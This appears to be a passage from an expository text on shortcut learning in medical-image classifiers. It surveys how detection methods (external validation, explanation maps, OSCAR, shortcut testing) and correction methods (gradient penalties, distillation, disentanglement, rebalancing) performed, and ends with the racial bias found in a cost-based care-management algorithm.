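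This evidence is suggestive at best. The small gap in AUC could arise even if the model relied on drains, because each group contained patients with and without a collapsed lung, and a drain cannot help to tell them apart when everyone in the group has one. The rise in confidence does not establish that the model relied on drains either. The researchers measured confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, which is the same for a confident mistake and a confident correct answer. The drain labels were also unreliable. Of the five images the researchers examined in detail, three showed a drain but were labelled as having none. In their other dataset, they found an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases. The study's most useful finding for a developer may be that a person can find many faults by looking at the images.

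### What external validation misses

External validation requires labelled images from other hospitals, including enough from ill patients. In the studies of pneumonia and COVID-19, it revealed that models relied on hospital-specific features, and it works even when nobody can examine a model's internal workings. But it cannot identify which feature caused a drop in performance.

Testing a model at new hospitals also misses illegitimate features that predict the outcome everywhere. Zech and colleagues pointed out that a model could rely on signs of common medical practice, such as the use of portable scanners for the sickest patients, and still do well at new hospitals while being of little clinical use. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the old and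 the new hospital, a detector can gain accuracy at both by estimating the patient's sex. Some of the networks' performance in the external test may therefore have come from features unrelated to the lungs.

### Explanation maps and planted shortcuts

DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to suspect markers before they looked at a map, because Zech's study had already reported them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagined an engineer with no such suspicion. The engineer receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and has only explanation methods to discover that it relies on a hospital's tag.

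The researchers created the fault themselves, so they knew what it was. They used hand X-rays, which a model had to sort into five age groups, knee X-rays, and dog photographs, which it had to sort by breed. In each experiment, they added one signal to all the training images of a single class, such as every hand X-ray of a child before puberty. The signal was a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

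They then confirmed that the model relied on the signal. Their spurious score takes images without the signal that the model assigns to some other class, and measures how often adding the signal moves them into the marked class:

score = P(marked class with the signal | another class without it).

A model counted as relying on the signal if the score was above 0.85, and as clean if the score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. This is a paired-input test repeated over many images.

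In the main experiments, the researchers compared each map from four techniques with an ideal map that highlighted only the planted signal. They used a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays with the tag in the picture.

| Technique | Model that relied on the tag | Clean model |
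|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 |

All four techniques highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, and only somewhat less when the model ignored it. In the dog photographs, the plain gradient maps matched the ideal map better for the clean model (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). A developer who sees a highlighted tag therefore cannot be sure that anything is wrong.

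An engineer who does not know about the tag might look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty model's maps of such images with the clean model's. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with Guided Backprop, so an engineer would have seen little difference. With the other techniques, it was between 0.35 and 0.39, a weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the fault did change those maps. But the changes did not indicate a tag, and an engineer would not normally have a clean model for comparison. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and no technique revealed it reliably even when the researchers knew it was there.

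Two other kinds of explanation did no better on unknown signals. TCAV estimates how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, with fewer false alarms than the maps, but it missed the blur. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It can find images that contain the signal, but only if the user starts from an image that also contains it.

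The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. For models that relied on a planted signal, the median was 4 when participants saw only predictions and 3 when they also saw any of the explanations. So explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the models. When the researchers warned participants about possible spurious signals, only those shown TCAV explanations rejected the models, with a median of 2. A radiologist might be quicker than these participants to distrust a map that highlights the corner of an X-ray, but would have no such advantage if the signal were a slight blur.

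*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing all kinds of explanation on this task, and argues that some may detect unknown spurious correlations after all. It does not dispute that the choice of method matters a great deal. On present evidence, a map is a reasonable way to find possible problems with a model but a poor basis for declaring it sound.

### Editing and generating images

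Editing an image directly tests whether a model relies on a suspected feature, which is why Adebayo and colleagues could use edits to establish the ground truth for judging the explanation methods. A tester only needs to be able to run the model and change the suspected feature on its own. A marker is easy to move, but a scanner's effects may be spread across the whole image. Edits can also create images unlike any real X-ray, and a model may respond to that difference instead of the feature. DeGrave and colleagues' random changes are a sensible safeguard against this.

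Generative networks can suggest features that nobody has thought of, because they learn whatever distinguishes the two groups of images. A detector may not rely on all of those differences, so DeGrave and colleagues ran the detectors on the generated images. The detectors usually switched to the opposite answer. Since each generated image differed in several ways, the manual edits were still needed to isolate the effect of the markers.

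### Encoded information and actual reliance

A probe can show that a network contains certain information without showing that its answers depend on it. Achara and colleagues showed this with networks that detected fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). They trained one network on 10,000 X-rays in which nearly all the women had the condition and nearly all the men did not, and another on balanced data. A probe could recover the patient's sex about equally well from both, with an AUC of 0.924 for the first network and 0.909 for the second. Yet the first network's results for its worst-served group of patients were much worse than the second's.

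In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a test that varies how much a network encodes about a patient's age and measures the effect. They trained networks to detect effusion and gave each a second output that estimated age. Training sends corrections back from each output to the rest of the network. Amplifying the corrections from the age output makes the network encode more about age, and reversing them makes it encode less. They trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 settings, then measured how accurately age could be recovered from each network and how unequal its error rates were across ages.

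If a network uses age as a shortcut, its unfairness should grow as it encodes age more strongly. In the original data, the correlation between unfairness and the error in recovering age from the network was weak, at −0.22 (negative because a larger error means the network encodes less about age). The correlation strengthened to −0.67 when the researchers removed patients to exaggerate the link between age and the disease, and it was not significant in balanced data. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of patients' age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on the exaggerated data. Training on the exaggerated data also raised the average AUC slightly, from 0.882 to 0.901, so anyone relying on ordinary testing would have preferred the less fair networks.

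Brown and colleagues accept that age can be a legitimate clue, so they count its effect as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving performance. Their method did not flag a skin model that was worse at recognising acne in older patients, because the correlation was not significant. But it was −0.18, close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, so borderline results deserve caution. Shortcut testing also requires a record of the attribute for every patient and the ability to retrain the model, which a hospital that buys one will rarely have. Because the test measures unfairness between groups, it could miss a feature that harms all of them equally.

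*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a free toolkit with more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts. Many need only a network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it converts images into. On artificial data containing no shortcut, three of the methods reported one every time. Requiring at least seven of 12 methods to agree removed the false alarms, but that rule would also have missed the weakest planted shortcuts, which only five methods flagged. On real chest X-rays, the toolkit found traces of sex, age and race in every network tested. As with a single probe, such traces are a reason to investigate but do not establish that a network relies on them.

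### OSCAR

Achara and colleagues published their method, OSCAR, in December 2025. It replaces the person looking at explanation maps with a statistical comparison of three networks. The first is the model under test. The second predicts a chosen attribute, such as the patient's sex, from the same kind of image. The third is a baseline trained for the medical task on data balanced for that attribute. For each network, OSCAR divides the maps into regions, ranks them by importance in each image, and takes each region's median rank across all images.

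It then asks whether the tested model and the attribute network favour the same regions for reasons that the baseline does not explain:

ρ = corr(e_T, e_A).

Here e_T is the part of the tested model's ranking that the baseline's ranking cannot predict, and e_A is the corresponding part of the attribute network's ranking. A high ρ suggests that the tested model relies on the attribute. For the effusion networks trained on extremely unbalanced X-rays, ρ ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the type of network and how the researchers divided the images. ρ fell towards zero as they made the data more balanced.

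OSCAR is a real advance on judging maps by eye. It can detect reliance on a patient's sex even when the signs are spread across the chest and no person would notice them, and its result comes with a statistical test. But it does not solve the problem that Adebayo and colleagues posed, because someone must still name the attribute. The images must also line up, poor explanation maps would weaken the result, and a reliance that affects only a few patients may disappear in the medians. When Achara and colleagues used the results to reduce the reliance, they succeeded with photographs of faces but achieved little with X-rays. Other researchers have changed the training itself to reduce the reliance in X-ray models.

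OSCAR could not have worked on the usual COVID-19 datasets either. Even with image source as the chosen attribute, no balanced baseline was possible, because every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. The remedy is to collect different data. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that each institution in a study should supply both positive and negative cases, and that clinicians should help list the likely confounders.

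### What a developer could have foreseen, and at what cost

The risk that an X-ray model would rely on the hospital was public by July 2018, when *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), an early version of Zech's study, reported the fall from 0.931 to 0.815. A leading medical journal published the full study that November. The first of the COVID-19 detectors that DeGrave and colleagues imitated appeared in March 2020, about 20 months after the early version. The detectors' developers worked under great pressure, but the study's warning about hospitals with different disease rates plainly applied to sources with rates of 100% and zero.

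DeGrave and colleagues' results were available from October 2020. On 16 June 2021, the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality listed the journal version, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), and highlighted the need for external validation. By then the danger was known beyond specialists. The case that a developer should have known of it is weaker before 2018. A careful developer might have reasoned that hospitals differ, but Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested the idea on X-rays.

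It is easier to foresee the kind of fault than the particular feature. At Mount Sinai, one department's images had black and white reversed. Someone could find this by expecting that departments might differ and looking at some images from each, without having predicted the reversal itself.

Several of the most informative checks take almost no effort. A developer with data from two hospitals can report the results for each separately and calculate how well the hospital alone predicts the disease. Either step would have exposed the inflated 0.931 without data from an outside hospital. DeGrave and colleagues also averaged all the images from each source, which made the differences in markers and borders visible. Free software such as the pipeline in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* can pick out the images that most need a person's attention. Developers can also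 test a suspect marker by swapping it between images, without retraining the model.

The other methods cost more, though perhaps not much for a company that sells medical software. One COVID-19 detector took about five hours to train on a single graphics card, and each generative network took about a week. If every network in a shortcut test also took five hours, training all 125 would take one card 26 days. External validation can be expensive when a developer has to negotiate for hospital records, but DeGrave and colleagues used only public images for theirs.

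A developer who did all this could still miss a feature that is invisible, unrecorded and common to every hospital. No method described here reliably finds such a feature, so missing one would be weak evidence of carelessness. It is harder to excuse a developer who looked at a few explanation maps, saw the lungs highlighted and stopped there, at least since Adebayo and colleagues published their results in 2022.

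## Training a network to ignore features that experts rule out

A developer who discovers that an X-ray model relies on a hospital's tag still has to correct the model. Someone could correct the additive pneumonia model by changing one curve, but a neural network spreads what it has learned over millions of weights, and no single weight represents the tag. Most corrections therefore change how the network is trained.

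Ordinary training gives a network only inputs and correct answers, and several rules often fit them. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, repeats a story about a father who points out sports cars to his young son from a motorway bridge. The boy soon says he understands, then calls an old red Beetle a sports car because he thinks all sports cars are red. The father could correct him in one sentence. Several research groups have looked for ways to give a network the same kind of correction.

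### A penalty for relying on marked inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let an expert mark the inputs that should not matter. The marks form a mask A, a table with a row for each training example and a column for each input, such as a pixel. The entry Aₙⱼ is 1 if input j is irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the weights that minimise

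L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 if it does not, ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to that class, xₙⱼ is the value of input j in example n, and the θᵢ are the model's weights. The first term is the ordinary prediction error, and the last is a common way to keep the weights small. The middle term is new and contains a derivative that measures how fast the summed log-probabilities change when input j changes slightly. The derivatives for all the inputs together make up the input gradient. Multiplying by A keeps only the derivatives for the marked inputs, and squaring counts increases and decreases equally. λ₁ sets how heavily the model is penalized for relying on a marked input.

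In an invented example, a pneumonia model has two inputs, a shadow on the lungs and a hospital's tag, each 1 when present and 0 when absent. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score z, and converts z into a probability of pneumonia, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For such a model, the derivative in the middle term is the input's weight times (1 − 2p). The table compares two models of this kind on an ill patient's image, which shows both the shadow and the tag. The expert has marked the tag, and λ₁ is 0.1.

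| | Model that relies on the tag | Model that relies on the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the shadow | 0.2 | 2 |
| Weight of the tag | 2 | 0.2 |
| Probability of pneumonia | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Prediction error | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Derivative for the tag | −1.6 | −0.16 |
| Penalty | 0.256 | 0.003 |
| Error plus penalty | 0.361 | 0.108 |

Ordinary training does not favor either model on this image, since even the sums of their squared weights are equal. Adding the penalty makes training favor the model that relies on the lungs.

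Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the prediction error are about the same size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger value the model did no better than chance. Developers cannot instead try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data, because those data normally contain the same shortcut, so the model would score best with no penalty. Ross and colleagues also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked inputs, because experts can mark the wrong place and an input may be irrelevant in one example but useful in another.

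### The 2017 experiments

The researchers first used pictures of five by five coloured pixels. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A network could use either rule to tell the classes apart, and it learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the other rule. They had to mark about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if the software included them in every batch of training examples.

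The next experiment used handwritten digits with a grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square matched the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network identified 96% of ordinary test digits correctly, but only 55% after training with the decoy squares. When the researchers marked the squares as features to ignore, accuracy returned to about 96%. They also combined measurements of iris flowers with measurements of breast tumours in one dataset. The network was 92% accurate with the flower measurements and 81% without them. After training with the penalty, its accuracy was almost the same with or without the flower measurements.

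A network was 94% accurate at telling newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. Its gradients highlighted sensible words such as "church", but also "edu" and "13". The experiment compared gradients with another explanation method, and no expert marked any words, so there is no figure for accuracy after correction.

These results show that the penalty can work in small networks when the researchers planted the shortcut themselves and so know exactly where it is. They are weaker evidence that the penalty works on medical images.

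### A series of models without a mask

Ross and colleagues also proposed a method for cases in which nobody knows which inputs to mark. It starts with an ordinary model and marks the inputs where that model's gradient is large (in most experiments, at least 67% of its largest value). A second model then trains with these marks as its mask, so it has to rely on other inputs. The software adds the second model's main inputs to the mask, trains a third model, and continues until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then chooses the model that relies on the most appropriate inputs.

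With the coloured pictures, the first two models learned the two rules and the third did no better than guessing. With the decoy digits, the second model was already as accurate as a network trained without decoys, although the last model sometimes used the squares again. On the newsgroup posts, test accuracy fluctuated between models.

The expert compares only a few models and need not suspect a particular shortcut beforehand. However, the method can exclude legitimate features as easily as illegitimate ones. If the first model happened to rely on the lungs, the second would have to rely on other features. The expert must also recognise the better model from its explanations, and the participants in Adebayo's experiments were not good at that.

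### Why a small gradient is not enough

A gradient penalty can miss a model's reliance on a forbidden feature because it measures only the effect of small input changes at the training examples. Suppose a tag's brightness t ranges from 0 (no tag) to 1 (fully bright), and the tag adds 3t² − 2t³ to the model's score. The slope of this curve, 6t − 6t², is zero at both ends. If every training image has either no tag or a fully bright one, the penalty is zero, yet adding a fully bright tag still raises the score by 1. A paired-input test would reveal this reliance by comparing the model's scores for the same image with and without the tag.

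Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, proved a related result for a family of smooth statistical models. A model's output can still change with an irrelevant input even if the gradient for that input is zero at every training point. Making the whole model smoother reduces the effect, but it also makes the model less responsive to the features it needs. In a demonstration with a small neural network, the boundary between the two classes ran in the right direction at each training point but curved between those points.

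An alternative is to alter the marked inputs during training while still requiring the right answer, which in effect builds the paired-input test into training. For each example, the software looks for the change to the marked inputs, within a set limit, that produces the largest error, and adds that error to the loss.

Adding random changes to the inputs that experts marked as irrelevant works less well when there are many of them. Heo and colleagues worked out a simple case with D irrelevant inputs, each an exact copy of the answer, and one relevant measurement whose random error has variance 1/K. If the software adds random changes to the irrelevant inputs, the relevant measurement gets a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, that weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant input but only 0.1 for 90. The border of an X-ray has thousands of pixels. The researchers got their best results by combining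 altered inputs with the gradient penalty, which cut the error rate by 20% to 90% compared with the best earlier method.

A gradient penalty has another weakness if the illegitimate feature and the legitimate one occupy the same pixels. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, gave each handwritten digit its own colour and then inverted the colours in the test images. An ordinary network got 0.2% of the test digits right, far below the 10% expected from guessing, and the gradient penalty did not improve this. Their own method, CDEP, splits a network's score into a part β that comes from a chosen group of inputs and a part γ for everything else, and penalises any difference between β and a target that the expert sets, usually zero. They penalised single pixels, which carry colour, and left groups of pixels free. This raised accuracy to only 31%, although converting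 the images to grey would have solved the problem.

Rieger and colleagues also tried CDEP on 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch beside them, but none of the cancers did. On test images without patches, the AUC was 0.87 after ordinary training and 0.89 with CDEP. It was 0.75 with the 2017 gradient penalty, though that method needs so much memory that the researchers could not try many settings. Leaving the photographs with patches out of the training data gave 0.88, so CDEP gained little over this simpler remedy. None of these figures covers the most dangerous case, a cancer with a patch beside it, because the dataset had none. The researchers could have tested this case by pasting patches onto photographs of cancers.

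*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) rejects its initial assumption that a developer can confirm a correction by looking at an explanation map. The researchers used experts' outlines of the relevant parts of medical images to train networks on data in which the disease was correlated with the hospital or the angle of the X-ray. Several of the methods helped when that correlation changed in the test data. But the networks whose maps best matched the experts' outlines were not reliably the ones that did best on new data. The match was close only in an artificial task of counting crosses, where the shortcut had a fixed place in the picture. Even there, the 2017 penalty made training unstable, although it kept the network from using the shortcut. The difference may arise because a scanner affects the whole image, leaving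 no particular region for an expert to outline.

### Lower accuracy on familiar data

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) have an expert correct the model during training. The model picks an image, predicts its class and shows which parts it relied on. The expert corrects the answer or marks the parts that should not matter. The software then either applies the gradient penalty to those parts or adds counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the marked parts altered and the answer unchanged. The model trains again, and the cycle repeats until the model is good enough. On pictures of clothes with decoy patches, using a simulated expert, accuracy on the test images rose from 48% to 82% with one counterexample per training image, and to 85% with either three counterexamples per image or the gradient penalty.

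In a more realistic trial, a network had to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves that the researchers had infected with a fungus. A network that used images at many wavelengths was 99% accurate, which made the researchers suspicious because the task is hard. Explanation maps showed that it recognised infected samples largely by the agar, the nutrient gel under the leaf. A plant physiologist ruled out the whole background, and the researchers retrained the network with the penalty. They had no images without the agar, so they tested both networks by replacing the background with average values, calculated in two ways.

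| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average of non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The gel is no use for examining plants in a field, but a developer who corrects a model may have to advertise a lower accuracy than a competitor who does not. Requiring developers to also report accuracy with the suspect feature altered would reduce that disadvantage.

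However, a drop in accuracy does not prove that the correction worked. On photographs of animals and buses, where only the horse photographs carried a source tag, correction lowered accuracy from 78% to 73%. The test photographs had the same tags, so these figures cannot show whether the corrected network would do better on photographs without tags. With ordinary colour photographs of the leaves, accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and the network still relied partly on the background under every setting the researchers tried. An expert can also rule out a useful feature. Schramowski and colleagues concede that even scientists do not always know the right reasons for a prediction, and that the effects of wrong feedback on a model are not yet well understood.

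### A small set of clean images

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, used a small set of images free of the shortcut instead of the expert's marks. They trained a teacher network on these images and a student network on the larger flawed dataset, with a loss that also penalized the student for differing from the teacher. They attached probes to both networks at several depths, so the student had to match the teacher's probabilities at intermediate layers as well as at the output.

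In the main experiments, the teacher had 20% of the data and the student had the rest. The researchers added a shortcut to every image of one class in the student's data: faint noise over the whole picture, a small square in a fixed place, or a square in a random place. The table gives the results for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, tested on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the disease. The gap is the difference between the share of ill patients a network finds when the shortcut points to the right answer and the share it finds when the shortcut points to the wrong one.

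| Planted shortcut | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, with a teacher | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.000 | 0.377 | 0.489 | 0.689 |
| Square in a fixed place | 1.000 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.747 |
| Square in a random place | 0.991 | 0.035 | 0.554 | 0.761 |

A gap of 1.000 means the ordinary network found every ill patient whose image had the shortcut and none whose image lacked it. The student came close to a network trained entirely on clean data, which had AUCs of 0.709, 0.755 and 0.752 on the same tests. On X-rays from another institution, the student trained with the fixed square had an AUC of 0.759, compared with 0.548 after ordinary training. Matching the teacher at intermediate depths was essential. When the student had to match only the final output, the gap for the fixed square was 0.662.

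The clean set can be small. A teacher trained on just 56 skin images still reduced the bias substantially. But the set has to be free of shortcuts, because the student's results were noticeably worse when only 5% of the teacher's images of ill patients contained the noise or the fixed square. Someone therefore has to know which features to keep out, and Boland and colleagues suggest starting with obvious ones, such as treatment devices and hospital logos. They tested only artificial shortcuts, so it is still unknown how well the method handles real chest drains.

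### Features with no place on the image

A patient's sex shows in many parts of a chest X-ray, so an expert cannot mark it for the network to ignore. Deleting it from the records does not help if other inputs carry the same information, just as wheezing could substitute for asthma in the pneumonia model. Removing a suspect input can be less effective than using it differently, as Rieger and colleagues found with data on whether defendants went on to commit another crime. An ordinary network wrongly recommended jail for 47% of black defendants who did not reoffend and 22% of white ones. Hiding race from the network hardly changed these rates (44% and 23%). Making the network give race more importance, so that it could learn how the other inputs differed between the groups, lowered them to 39% and 20% with no loss of accuracy.

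Feature disentanglement tries to separate the information inside the network. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several methods on chest X-rays, eye scans and handwritten digits. Their network reduced each image to four numbers, two for predicting the disease (z₁) and two for predicting the suspect feature (z₂). The loss was

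L = prediction error + λ D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures how strongly the two pairs depend on each other. The researchers tried three measures. Distance correlation is zero only if the pairs are independent. MINE trains a further network to estimate how much one pair reveals about the other. MMD compares the distributions of the two pairs. They also tested adversarial training, which makes the network encode less about the suspect feature in the way that Brown's shortcut testing did for age. The simplest method, rebalancing, changes no part of the network and just repeats the rare kinds of image until the feature no longer predicts the disease.

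For the X-rays, they chose training images so that 95% were either men with fluid around the lungs or women without it. They tested the networks on ordinary images and on a set with the pattern reversed. The table also shows how long training took and how often a simple classifier could recover a patient's sex from z₁, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, inverted test | Sex recovered from z₁ | Minutes |
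|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |
| MINE and rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 50% | 23 |
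| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% | 5 |
| MMD and rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 60% | 1 |

Rebalancing, MINE, and distance correlation combined with rebalancing all performed well, and on the X-rays they differed by less than the variation between training runs. The differences were clearer on the eye scans, where the researchers added an artificial pattern as the shortcut. The AUC on the inverted test was 0.74 after ordinary training, 0.90 with rebalancing, 0.97 with MINE, and 0.98 with distance correlation and rebalancing. Müller and Berens favour the last method because it trains much faster than MINE.

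Without rebalancing, distance correlation and MMD were almost useless on the X-rays. Müller and Berens suggest that MMD did poorly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler reason may be that two pairs of numbers can have the same distribution even when they are exact copies of each other, and MMD would not detect the problem. Rebalancing left more information about sex in z₁ than the best methods did, but the network seems to have relied on it very little, since it did nearly as well on the inverted test.

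The benefit also depends on how strong the shortcut is. On the digits, no method helped much until at least 85% of the images with the suspect feature belonged to one class, but on the X-rays several methods helped at 70%.

These are good results, but only for a single known shortcut that is labeled on every image. Müller and Berens warn that a network may switch to another shortcut when it can no longer use the first. Rebalancing also needs at least a few examples of the rare combinations, so it could not have fixed the COVID-19 detectors, whose developers had none. The benchmark did not compare these methods with penalties on gradients or contributions.

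### The cost of expert marking

At 30 seconds per image, a radiologist would need 180 hours to mark a dataset the size of Rieger's, a little over eight hours to mark 1,000 images, and 25 minutes to mark 50. Either of the two smaller sets was enough for Ross's coloured pictures, but there is no reason to expect so few to be enough for real X-rays. Schramowski and colleagues describe the number of corrections a model needs as an open question.

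Experts can often save time by stating a rule. The plant physiologist decided once that the background never matters, and that decision covered every leaf. Rieger and colleagues had software divide each skin photograph into regions and mark those whose colour was far from that of typical white skin. A rule like this still needs checking, because on a patient with dark skin it might mark the skin itself. Heo and colleagues consider marking by hand impractical in many cases and recommend automating it when the irrelevant feature is easy to recognise or appears systematically.

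Developers can also direct a network towards the right features instead of marking the wrong ones. *Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of doing this in the first stage of training a medical image network: using outlines of the lesions, using relations between images, and matching each image with a short medical text. All three drew the network's attention towards the lesions, and the texts worked best. Software derived each text from the image's diagnosis, so nobody had to mark the images for this method. But these attention maps are weak evidence that the shortcuts have gone, given what Viviano and colleagues found.

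Rebalancing was the easiest effective remedy in the benchmark, requiring only a record of the suspect feature for each image and no medical expert. Hospitals routinely record a patient's sex, and a developer who pools images normally knows which hospital each one came from. Once a developer knows that a model relies on such a feature, and the data include enough of the rare combinations, the effort of rebalancing is a poor excuse for leaving the model as it is.

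## Two hospital tools in use: care costs as a stand-in for need, and late sepsis alerts

The pneumonia and X-ray models described so far were mostly research projects, but two commercial products were already influencing the care of many patients when outside researchers found serious faults in them. One ranked patients for extra care by how much they were likely to cost. The other warned of sepsis, often after a doctor had started treating it.

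### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their doctor. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to pick the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the largest of these products. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers took 6,079 black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital and compared their scores with their medical records from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

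The software calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its developer had trained it to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year, as a proxy for need for care.

Sicker people usually cost more to treat, but only if they get care. In a causal graph, illness and access to care each have an arrow pointing to cost. Everyone in the study had insurance, but an insured patient may still lack transport or be unable to leave work or children. Black patients may also receive less care because of discrimination, or seek less because they distrust the health system. On average, black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

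Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients who live nearby, but only $1,600 on patients who live far away and miss appointments. If a programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, nearby patients need four conditions to qualify and distant patients need five. With more accurate cost predictions, the programme would only apply this unequal threshold more precisely.

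Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. For a score R and an outcome Y, it does if

E[Y | R, black] = E[Y | R, white],

where E is the average. When Y was the following year's cost, the two sides were nearly equal. At the median score, for example, black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. When Y was health, they were not. At the threshold for automatic selection, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At any given score, black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. The researchers estimated that the difference in diabetes alone corresponded to a 30% difference in mortality.

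A developer who tested the software against its own target would therefore have found it accurate and even-handed. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that under a conventional validity check, cost would have counted as a reliable measure and the model would have passed.

### What a different target would have changed

In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues moved places from healthier white patients just above the threshold to sicker black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation compared patients by the illnesses they went on to have, which no developer knows when calculating a score.

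Retraining gives a better idea of what the developer could have achieved. The researchers trained new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest, again without race as an input. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model, so a health system that cared only about spending might reasonably have preferred the cost model.

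The developer's choice to predict cost was conventional. The programmes exist partly to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. But the programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, while increasing spending on primary care. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore suggest avoidable costs, such as those of emergency visits and hospital stays, as another possible target. Even a perfect measure of need would not show who benefits most from the programmes, which is a causal question. Health systems assume that the neediest patients do.

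Doctors could decide whom to enrol, but they corrected the scores very little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

### Who found it, and what happened next

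The hospital had the scores, diagnoses and race data needed to find the problem. An analyst could have counted chronic conditions at each score without seeing the software's formula or retraining it. The manufacturer could have run a similar check. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked, the manufacturer confirmed the bias on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients after the researchers reported it. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target combining predicted cost with predicted chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

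A reviewer could also have predicted the direction of the error before training began. Obermeyer and colleagues note that it had been known for at least two decades that less is spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Yet outside academics found the fault, and they say their access was unusual because companies normally keep such algorithms private. Nearly the whole industry used cost the same way, which illustrates why custom is not a safe measure of reasonable care.

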